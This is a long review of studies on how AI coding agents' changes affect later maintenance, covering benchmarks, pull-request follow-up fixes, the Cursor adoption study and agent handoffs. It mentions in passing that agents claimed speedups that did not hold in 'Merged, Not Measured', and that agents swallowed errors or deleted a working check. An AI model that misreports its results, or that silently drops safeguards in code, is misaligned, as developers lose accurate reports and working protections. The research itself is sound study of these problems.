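A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, produced the labels for changed behaviour. A human auditor checked 50 labels and agreed with the model in 48 cases on whether input checks or error handling had changed, though the auditor saw the model's answer first. With labels from a second model, Kimi K2.6, the odds ratio was 1.70.

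The examples show how such a change can do harm later. In a C program, the original function returned zero when an operation failed, so the calling code could react. For certain error messages, the agent's replacement printed the error and carried on. In a TypeScript project, the agent gave a user interface option a "disabled" property that the original lacked, and clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. In the second step, the agent gave a new option the same property, and all nine follow-up tests failed.

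Direct links like these were a minority. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which the task succeeded only with the human-written version and the agent's replacement differed from that version in more than style. The model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and found no link in 195.

### Three changes in a row

In CodeThread, an agent never builds on code that fails the existing tests, although this happens in real projects whenever nobody notices a fault. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation in a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. The benchmark has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, each made up of three changes, called events, from the project's real history. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file.

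In Pan and colleagues' experiment, an agent makes the first change on the developers' code. It then attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once on top of its own. In both settings, the agent starts each change in a fresh session, and hidden tests score the results. Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes in order and kept only sequences in which the tests for earlier changes continued to pass, apart from tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. This rules out the project's own history as the reason an agent's version fails an earlier test.

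The five systems tested were mini-SWE-agent, SE-Agent, OpenHands, Claude Code and Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing its own. Each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The runs produced 1,996 pairs of results for the second and third events.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own earlier work than on human-written code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). They did worse in all ten combinations of system and model, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. The gap averaged 4.0 points at the second event and 7.2 at the third, when the agent was building on two of its own changes.

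The first event serves as a control, because both settings start from identical code and any difference there is due to chance. The difference was 1.8 points in favour of the agent's own history, so random variation is unlikely to explain the later losses. CodeThread has no such control.

A stricter score counts an event as a success only if all tests from earlier events also pass. By this score, agents succeeded in 33.6% of later events on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own. No combination got through all three events on its own code in more than 24% of episodes.

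The 33.6% is itself a poor result. Agents solved about 46% of the later tasks on the developers' code, where every earlier test passed at the start, averaged over the ten combinations. In roughly a quarter of those successes, then, the agent's change broke something an earlier change had established. The quality of the inherited code cannot explain these new regressions.

When agents succeeded in both settings, they needed about the same effort. Over 325 such events, they used a median of about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on agent-written code.

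### Where the loss is concentrated

Pan and colleagues then grouped the later events by the state of the agent's own code at the start. In the table, "full success" means that the new tests and all earlier tests pass at the end. The last two columns give the difference between agent-written and human-written code in percentage points.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Full success on developers' code | Full success on agent's code | Difference in full success | Difference on the new task alone |
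| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task is still open | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed at least one earlier test. Agents fully succeeded from such a start only 1.9% of the time, partly because full success by definition required them to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned and that they could not see in any test. The last column ignores the earlier tests, so it is more informative. Agents solved the new task 7.6 points less often when the inherited code had failures. Weighted by the number of pairs, these starts account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost overall.

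When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row leaves out events in which an earlier change had already solved the next task, and a few that the experimenters could not check. The difference in that row is +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split, though it had no human-written code for comparison. Ten agents built 73 features in 2 to 10 stages, each agent always working on its own code. Agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. Task difficulty explains only a little of this gap, because the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0% when different agents were compared at the same stage of the same feature. Some of the gap probably exists because stronger agents were more likely to have passed the earlier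 stage. When agents had passed every earlier stage, their success rate did not trend downward at later stages.

### Two failures in the code

The python_unidiff project reads diffs, which are text files that list the changed lines in a program. In one episode of SWE-Maintain, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a helper, `PatchSet.from_string`, that accepts a diff as a string. The existing code took an open file as input. The developers wrapped the string in `StringIO`, which makes it behave like a file, while the agent split it into lines with `splitlines()`.

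`StringIO` and `splitlines()` treat line endings differently, although they look interchangeable. From the text `"a\nb\n"`, a `StringIO` object yields `"a\n"` and `"b\n"`, whereas `splitlines()` drops the line endings and gives `"a"` and `"b"`, so the hidden tests failed. At the next event, the agent had to make the `PatchSet` constructor accept strings too. It used `StringIO` on the developers' code and passed, but on its own code it reused the `splitlines()` it found in the helper and failed for the same reason.

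The second agent session had no sign that anything was wrong, because the tests were hidden and the old code looked deliberate. Agents rarely notice such faults on their own. In FeatureArc, they missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that came after a failed stage. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so Wang and colleagues see detection rather than repair as the main weakness.

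The parse_crontab project, which interprets schedules for recurring jobs, produced a different kind of failure with the same agent and model. The first task was to make the code run under Python 3, which no longer has the older `xrange` function or the `long` number type. The developers added definitions at the top of the file, for use anywhere in it:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    _number_types = (int, float)
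    xrange = range
```

The agent changed only the function that the task exercised, replacing `xrange` with `range` and writing `(int, float)` directly into the type check. The change was correct, and both versions passed the tests for both the first and second events.

Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` and `_number_types`, names that existed in the developers' version but not in the agent's. As a result, when the agent came to the third task, accepting `-sun` as the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed with a `NameError` in code unrelated to the task.

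The example is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code could see the shared definitions. An agent working alone might never have written code that depended on those definitions. But this mismatch could easily occur in a project where both people and agents make changes.

### Broken behaviour or messy code

Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of inherited test failures and much less of code debt (working code that is harder to build on). They advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. The advice about keeping tests passing is well supported, but the case against reviewing structure is weaker.

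In CodeThread, agents lost about 5.5 points even though every replacement function passed the existing tests. The comparable figure in SWE-Maintain is −1.1 points, which is for the new task alone and has a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.6. SWE-Maintain's +2.7 is for the stricter score. The two results still differ, but by less than a comparison of −5.5 with +2.7 would suggest.

Differences in the tests may explain part of what remains. SWE-Maintain's hidden tests target exactly the change the agent was supposed to make, so they are a fairly specific check. CodeThread relies on whatever tests the project had for the old function, and these can miss a changed default or a swallowed error. A change of this sort was the strongest predictor in the agent's first step in CodeThread, while complexity predicted nothing. Both experiments are therefore compatible with the view that broken behaviour causes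 most of the harm, provided that "behaviour" includes what no test covers. If so, a passing test suite is weaker protection than Pan and colleagues' advice implies.

The parse_crontab failure does not fit even this wider description. The agent's code behaved correctly, but the later task failed because of how the agent had organised the fix, which makes it a case of code debt. Such cases occur in SWE-Maintain but are not the main pattern. Among the 619 events with a clean start, agents succeeded only on the developers' code in 36 and only on their own code in 53.

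SWE-Maintain, like SWE-CI, hides the earlier tests from the agent, so its results are probably worse than a team with a good test suite would see. The figure of 68% failing starts is closer to what a team would see if it merged agents' changes without adding tests.

In 38% of the inherited failures that Pan and colleagues classified, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 28% came from events in which the agent had produced no valid change, so the next session inherited an unfinished task. A further 26% involved missing names, missing attributes or mismatched signatures (a function's signature is its name and the parameters it accepts), and 9% were unclear.

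Some of the mismatched names may only reflect a different choice. The instructions had a median length of 24 words and did not specify the developers' design, yet the hidden tests often came from the developers and called functions by the developers' names. This favors the human-written code, but it cannot explain the whole effect, because agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often when the inherited failures were all wrong results.

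FeatureArc reduces this problem by telling agents the required names and signatures in advance, but agents still got them wrong. In 228 failed stages, the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling, and interface mismatches caused 61.4% of these failures. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the specification the agent had just received, so a mismatched name can be a mistake and not just a difference in taste.

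In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) isolated the effect of messy code by making six pairs of repositories with the same behaviour but different code quality. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean repository by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository. In one pair, the clean version had 0.73 rule violations per thousand lines and the messy one had 20.66.

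Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks, ten times each on clean code and ten times each on messy code, for 660 runs in total. Its pass rate was the same on both. On clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both experimenters work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, but an unchanged pass rate does little to promote it. This is good evidence that moderately messy code makes an agent work harder on a single task but doesn't make it less likely to succeed.

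There is little evidence about what happens after many changes. An episode in SWE-Maintain has three events, so an agent never builds on more than two earlier changes. Erosion of the kind that Orlanski and colleagues measured might take longer to have an effect. In SWE-Milestone's longer sequences, Deng and colleagues found that agents' effort relative to the same milestones in isolation rose sharply in the final tenth of a run. That code had also accumulated failing tests, so the extra effort could come from those or from erosion.

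Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of an agent's earlier change that predicted trouble with the next task, including its size, its complexity and the number of other parts that depended on it. None predicted it reliably, but with only the 36 failures to analyze, the uncertainty is large. One result is weak evidence of code debt. Among tasks that an agent had failed on the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed on its own code if its earlier change had been simpler than the developers' version. Success was also more likely if that change had already touched the functions the next task needed.

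### One system throughout

In SWE-Maintain, each system continues its own work with the same model, and both settings withhold the earlier conversation. CodeThread also pairs each model with its own code. Both experiments therefore provide evidence about inherited defects, but they do not test a new model that takes over an older one's code, or a session that receives extra information about earlier decisions.

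*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug fixes, comes closer to testing the effect of extra information. It contains 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in total, from 54 Python projects. Agents worked through each chain in three ways, starting each bug from the developers' code, from their own code in a new session, or from their own code with the conversation about the earlier bugs still in context. The runs on the developers' code provide a comparison between a task's difficulty and the effect of the code it inherits, although Pan and colleagues write that ChainSWE cannot separate the two.

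Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when working on the developers' code and 36.5% when working on their own. On its own code, GPT-5.5 fixed 62.5% of first bugs, 40.5% of second bugs and 28.2% of third bugs. The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since its fix rate on the developers' code rose from 61.2% to 70.4% and then 75.9%.

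The 22-point drop is larger than the 14.0-point drop in SWE-Maintain, but Jin and colleagues' design may have inflated it. When agents worked on the developers' code, the repository also contained the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which the agents could read and run. The researchers also kept only chains in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code, which favours that setting.

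When a later failure could be traced to a single shared file, the earlier fix had usually done too little, with omissions outnumbering excessive edits by about nine to one. In one chain from the MONAI project, the developers' fix covered five files, while the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent made the right change to the file it was working on. As in parse_crontab, the agent had fixed the visible symptom but left out the wider change that later work needed.

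Keeping the conversation raised the average from 36.5% to just 36.9%, and only GPT-5.5 gained noticeably, from 42.2% to 46.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the damage is already in the repository and a longer conversation cannot undo it. The content of the conversation may matter too. In the online shop example, the first session's transcript would have helped the next session because it recorded why the check was there. But if an agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed a bug, its transcript will contain the same mistake.

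## What happens to agent-written changes after they are merged

Benchmarks such as SWE-Maintain hide the tests from the agent, and nobody reads the code before the next task begins. In a real project, the agent can usually run the tests, and a person may review its pull request. These checks should stop many faults, and several groups have looked for the ones that are merged anyway, mostly in the public records of open-source projects and in one case in a company's private records.

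### Follow-up fixes

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) collected 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 5,044 by humans, then checked whether a later pull request had repaired each one. All came from popular open-source repositories and dated from late December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

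The search first collected candidate fixes, which were changes with the type "fix" in the dataset that entered the same repository within 30 days of the original change and edited at least one of the same files, not counting files that change almost every time, such as changelogs. These criteria also include fixes for problems the original change didn't cause. For example, if one pull request adds a date filter to a search page and another corrects an old spelling mistake on that page a week later, the second is a candidate although the first broke nothing. Of the agents' merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix.

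Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs of pull requests and judged whether the later one fixed the specific change the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. In a check of 60 fixes the model had confirmed, 54 were genuine, and the error rate was the same for agents' and humans' merges.

By this standard, 4.5% of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of records needed a fix within that time. This is far below the 68% of later tasks in SWE-Maintain that started from code with a failing test, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed and repaired, while hidden tests also reveal faults that nobody has noticed.

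For the comparison with humans, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only the period that both groups cover. In that period, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%) had a verified fix. Pooling all repositories like this can mislead. Suppose project A fixes 10% of all merges and project B fixes 2%, whoever wrote them. If agents do most of their work in A and humans in B, agents will look worse in the pooled figures without being worse in either project. The study avoids this with the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares agents and humans inside each repository i and then combines the results:

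Odds ratio = Σ(aᵢdᵢ ÷ nᵢ) ÷ Σ(bᵢcᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Here a and b are the numbers of agent merges with and without a fix, c and d are the same for human merges, and n is the total. Across the 218 repositories with both agent and human merges, the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39) for an agent's merge as for a human's in the same project. This amounts to about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

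The interval is wide, and the comparison does not match pull requests by size or difficulty. The higher fix rate could also reflect quicker repair, because a team with an agent at hand may have it fix small problems right away instead of postponing them. More defects in the agents' code are still the most natural explanation. The true rates are probably higher for both groups, since the method misses repairs made after 30 days or in a different file.

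The same agent that wrote the change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Humans opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the remaining 3%. Excluding Claude Code, which had only two such fixes, the share opened by the same agent ranged from 59.2% for Codex to 95% for Copilot. "The same agent" means the same product, so the fix normally came from a new session, perhaps with a newer model. The figures do not show who noticed the fault, and a person may have found it and told the agent to fix it.

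Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that when a programmer leaves a human team, an experienced colleague can take over the abandoned code, but when an agent writes a change and then repairs it, there is no such colleague. People do still work on files that agents create, though. The paper cites a study of 508 such files by Sawada and colleagues, in which humans made 83.2% of all commits.

Apart from the number of commits, little about a pull request at the time of merging predicted whether it would later need a fix. Among pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. To use its review time well, a team could start with the changes that took the agent many commits.

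### How long flaws stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced individual flaws for longer than 30 days. They examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories, all with records naming an AI tool as author or co-author. They ran static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, on each changed file as it stood before and after the commit. They attributed a warning to the commit if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same warning in the repository's latest version.

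About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns, such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain. Another 6% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security risks.

Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The survival rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% beyond that. Teams do not seem to work steadily through old warnings, since the oldest issues should then have the lowest rate. The figures would fit a pattern in which flaws either disappear early or stay for a long time, although the age groups contain different projects and tools.

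One of the serious errors was in firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. In a commit meant to undo an accidental change to caching, Devin made a function pass on an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed the error 42 days later, too late to count as a follow-up fix in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, added a web request without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever. The problem was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

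The survival figure is approximate. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real problems and that the verdict on survival was right in about 85%. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deleted the whole file. More importantly, the study doesn't compare AI commits with human ones, so it is unclear whether 22.7% is unusual. Liu and colleagues left out that comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to build a sample that is reliably human. They found that the AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

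*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written code in 182 repositories. Agent-written code did not consistently need more maintenance, but a larger share of its maintenance was corrective, and it introduced more security weaknesses. Other studies disagree about whether agents' code changes more or less often than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) traces such conclusions to measurement choices, such as whether researchers compare code within one repository or across many, and how long they follow it. Survival is also an ambiguous measure, since code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

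### Projects before and after they adopted Cursor

Studies of single changes miss effects that build up across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study covered 806 open-source repositories that contained Cursor configuration files. It used the first commit of such a file as the adoption date, which fell between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared these repositories with 1,380 others that never adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had similar month-by-month activity.

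Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's warnings rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while those of similar projects rise from 100 to 120 over the same months. The growth of 20% would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, an increase of 25%. To do this for hundreds of projects with different adoption dates, He and colleagues fitted a model to all the months without Cursor and used it to predict what each adopter would have looked like without the tool. The effect is the average gap between the actual and the predicted values:

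Effect = average of (Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ)

Y is the logarithm of the outcome for project i in month t, and Ŷ is the prediction. An effect of 0.348 on this scale is an increase of e^0.348 − 1, or about 42%.

| Outcome | Average change | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | Up 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, then no clear gain |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Several times the normal level at its peak, but no clear gain after two months |
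| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Throughout the six months measured |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Throughout the six months measured |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | No clear effect |

The projects' speed gain lasted about two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. A second analysis suggests that most of the extra warnings came from having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after allowing for the size of the codebase.

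The second analysis finds that projects slow down after warnings and complexity rise, but the effect is too small to explain why the gain in speed faded. Complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit. He and colleagues think it more likely that many developers tried the tool with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less. The gain persisted in months when a team was still editing its Cursor configuration, and so presumably still using the agent. Warnings and complexity also rose more among the more committed users, which strengthens the case that the tool caused the rise.

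GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes, reported a worse trend in June 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication is up 81%, code that catches errors without examining their cause is up 47%, and refactoring of legacy code has fallen 74% since 2023. The dataset covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, according to ITWeb. LeadDev also reports a 70% fall in reuse, but ITWeb describes the 70% as a fall in refactoring.

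These figures come from GitClear, a vendor with a commercial interest in alarm about code quality. They compare years rather than projects with and without agents, so other industry changes since 2023 could have contributed to the differences. Orlanski and colleagues also saw duplication rise in their benchmark, but the Cursor study found no significant effect on duplication.

The figure on error handling is more credible because it has independent support. Overly broad error handling, which can hide failures, was the most common issue in Liu and colleagues' data, with 41,374 cases. In Patel and colleagues' paired experiments, a change in error handling or input checks was the clearest sign in the agent's first step that the next task would fail.

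### A company that doubled its output

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a software company whose technical chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

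Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. If agents' code often broke things in obvious ways, reverts should have increased faster than output. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These data cover a longer and more recent period than the Cursor study's and come from a company with professional review.

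A revert requires that someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and can still remove that change without breaking later work. In the example of the online shop whose agent deleted the check against double orders, complaints about extra parcels may take weeks to reach a programmer, who then has to connect them with an old commit described as a simplification. By then, other changes may depend on the simplified code, so the programmer writes a new fix instead of reverting the old commit, and the company's records would list it as a bug fix. In estimates by He and colleagues for April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones.

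The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays the same. If 2% of 1,000 monthly changes need reverting, that is 20 changes. If volume grows 3.1 times, as it did at the company, the same 2% is 62 changes. The company's revert share actually fell a little, but each developer still produced about 1.4 times as many reverts as before.

Human review did not keep up with the volume of pull requests, because the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human attention per change, a flat revert rate could mean that the code was as good as before or that the company was finding fewer faults. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and say that their measures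 do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

People also review AI-written changes less often than other changes in open source, though the gap is smaller there. In AI research repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those made with AI. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit many such changes probably account for it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found that projects that merged more code without review had a larger maintenance burden from agents' code, which suggests that less review leads to more maintenance.

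Some faults do not lead to a revert or a fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that maintainers had merged and that agents claimed would make a program faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower, and nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover.

### Who wrote the code, with which model and what information

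Field studies have to infer from traces who wrote the code. Codex signs its pull requests, but its commits appear under the developer's name, and fewer than 2% of them carry any marker. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore could not measure how much of a Codex pull request a person had written. Unmarked agent code can also be counted as human-written. If agents' code does need more repairs, this makes the measured difference in repairs too small.

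The model is usually unknown as well. Cursor users can choose among models from several companies, and the Cursor study has no record of their choices. The 802-developer study covers three Claude model releases, but the company's logs do not record who switched or when. He and colleagues tried to estimate each release's effect from its date. As a check, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases. The data therefore cannot show whether a model upgrade helped or harmed the code.

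Missing context is even harder to detect, because none of these studies recorded what the agent had been told. A follow-up fix looks the same whether the agent lacked a fact about the warehouse, copied an earlier mistake or misread a clear instruction. Many of the Cursor repositories had a rules file, a kind of context file, which could have helped identify missing context. But He and colleagues used these files to date Cursor's adoption and gauge its continued use, and did not compare their contents.

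## Agents that take over another agent's unfinished work

Unlike field researchers, experimenters can control what information an agent has, by stopping one agent mid-task and choosing what its successor sees. The point where one agent takes over from another is called a handoff. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, gave successors the same half-finished code with different amounts of information about how it was written. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, also varied the information, but had a weaker model hand over to a stronger one or the reverse.

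### Four views of a half-finished task

KC and Budathoki used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each rated as taking a programmer 15 minutes to four hours. A mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-27B, began each task. The researchers froze the repository at up to three moments: after Qwen's first edit to the source code, after the next test or build result, and after its first edit in response to a failure. This produced 181 handoff points.

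At each point, a successor got the original task description, the frozen repository and one of four views of Qwen's work:

- Repository only: no record at all, just the files as Qwen left them.
- Raw trace: the full log of Qwen's commands, their output, its edits and its failed attempts.
- Summary notes: a prose summary that Qwen wrote from the log.
- Structured notes: a form with fixed fields. A script fills in facts such as the changed files and the latest test command and result. Qwen fills in the rest, including what it did, what it is unsure about, what might need undoing and what to do next.

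A shortened example of a structured note lists one changed file, the exact test command, a failed edge-case check, and advice to start with that failure. A successor with only the repository sees the changed file but has to find out for itself that the change doesn't work yet. Every successor's prompt included instructions to check any notes against the code and to keep existing changes that already solved the task.

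Rediscovery cost is the extra work a successor does to find out what its predecessor already knew. KC and Budathoki measured work in two ways. Agent events count each action by the model and each result from a tool. Cumulative prompt tokens add up all the text the model reads over the whole run, including text that the harness sends again at every step. The saving from a record is then

Saving = 1 − (work with the record ÷ work with the repository only)

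If a successor needs 99 events with only the repository and 41 with the raw trace, the saving is 1 − 41/99, or 59%. This measure doesn't count the work of writing the notes.

The successors were three models of similar size: Qwen itself, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2. The figures for events and tokens are medians.

| Successor | View | Tasks solved | Agent events | Prompt tokens |
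| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
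| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Every kind of record saved work for every successor. The raw trace made the first prompt about twelve times as long (a median of 87,000 characters against 7,200), but the successor needed so many fewer steps that its total reading halved. The savings held up when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each, and also when Gemma or Devstral did the first part of the work. The weakest result was for Gemma with structured notes, where a comparison of matched runs estimated the saving in events at between 1% and 18%.

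### Whether missing context caused failures

The effect on success was smaller. The raw trace raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the three gains. The two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral, since the gains of 1.1 to 5.0 points for Qwen and Gemma could be noise. Missing context therefore mostly made Qwen and Gemma slower, while Devstral also solved substantially fewer tasks.

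Many of Devstral's lost solutions came from tasks that were already finished when it took over. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, Qwen's code already passed the official tests, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Given only the repository, Devstral ended with a failing solution in 14 of these 61 cases, Qwen in 7 and Gemma in 3. With summary notes, Devstral failed in one. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, 13 of the 17 tasks that Devstral gained from summary notes were already finished at handoff. This resembles the online shop, where an agent deleted a working check because nothing in the repository explained it.

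At another 110 handoff points, the task was still unfinished. Qwen solved 26 of these tasks with the repository only and 31 with its best view. Gemma's total rose from 19 to 26 and Devstral's from 15 to 27. More than 70% of the unfinished tasks remained unsolved whichever view the successor had, so most of these failures must have had causes other than missing information, such as the difficulty of the task or the limits of the model.

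Notes also lose information. In a task from the pytest project, the structured note left it unclear whether the latest tests had passed. The successor given that note failed, while those given the raw trace or the prose summary succeeded. In a task from the Sphinx project, only the structured note led to a solution. It recorded the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about Qwen's partial fix. KC and Budathoki ran each view only once per handoff point in the main study, so these individual results may be due to chance. They also saw successors trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and continue with an approach that didn't work.

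### Changing the model in mid-task

Several coding agents let users switch models with a command while a task is running. A user may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one if the cheap model gets stuck, which Ganz and colleagues call escalation. Or the user may use the strong model for the difficult thinking, then switch to the cheap one for the rest, which they call a downshift. They tested both directions on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

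They set seven switch points, based on how many steps the first model usually needs for a task of the same difficulty. On a task of medium difficulty, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Opus after 8 to 23. The files that the first model had edited always stayed in place. The new model received one of the following along with them:

- the full record, meaning the whole conversation word for word, with no sign that another model had produced it
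- a summary by the old model
- a summary by the new model, which first read the full record
- nothing but the files, with a message that an earlier agent had worked on the task

For escalation, Ganz and colleagues added two controls in which the strong model restarts from the original code, without the weak model's conversation or edits. One control includes the cost of the weak model's work up to the switch, and the other includes the cost of a complete run by the weak model. The researchers calculated both from existing runs, so a restart has exactly the same success rate as the strong model working alone.

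Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The restart row uses the first control. A single model's results differ between the two directions because each direction includes only the tasks that its first model hadn't finished by the switch.

| What the new model receives | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
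| Full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by old model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by new model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Restart by strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | – | – |
| Weak model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
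| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

### When starting again is better

A user might lose patience while Haiku is still working on a task and switch to Opus. Over 100 such tasks, Opus solves about 69 if it continues from the full record, at a total cost of $161. If it starts over without Haiku's work, it solves about 79 for $90, made up of the $18 already spent on Haiku and $72 for Opus. Each solved task costs $2.33 with the full record and $1.14 with the restart. If Haiku finished every task before its work was thrown away, the total would still be only $112.

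Ganz and colleagues express the benefit of a switch as the share of the gap between the two models that it closes:

Quality recovery = (solve rate after the switch − weak model's rate) ÷ (strong model's rate − weak model's rate)

For Opus with Haiku's full record, the ratio is (69.2 − 60.7)/(79.2 − 60.7), or about 46%. The published figure is 47% because it averages the ratio over the switch points. For Sol with Luna's full record, it is 36%.

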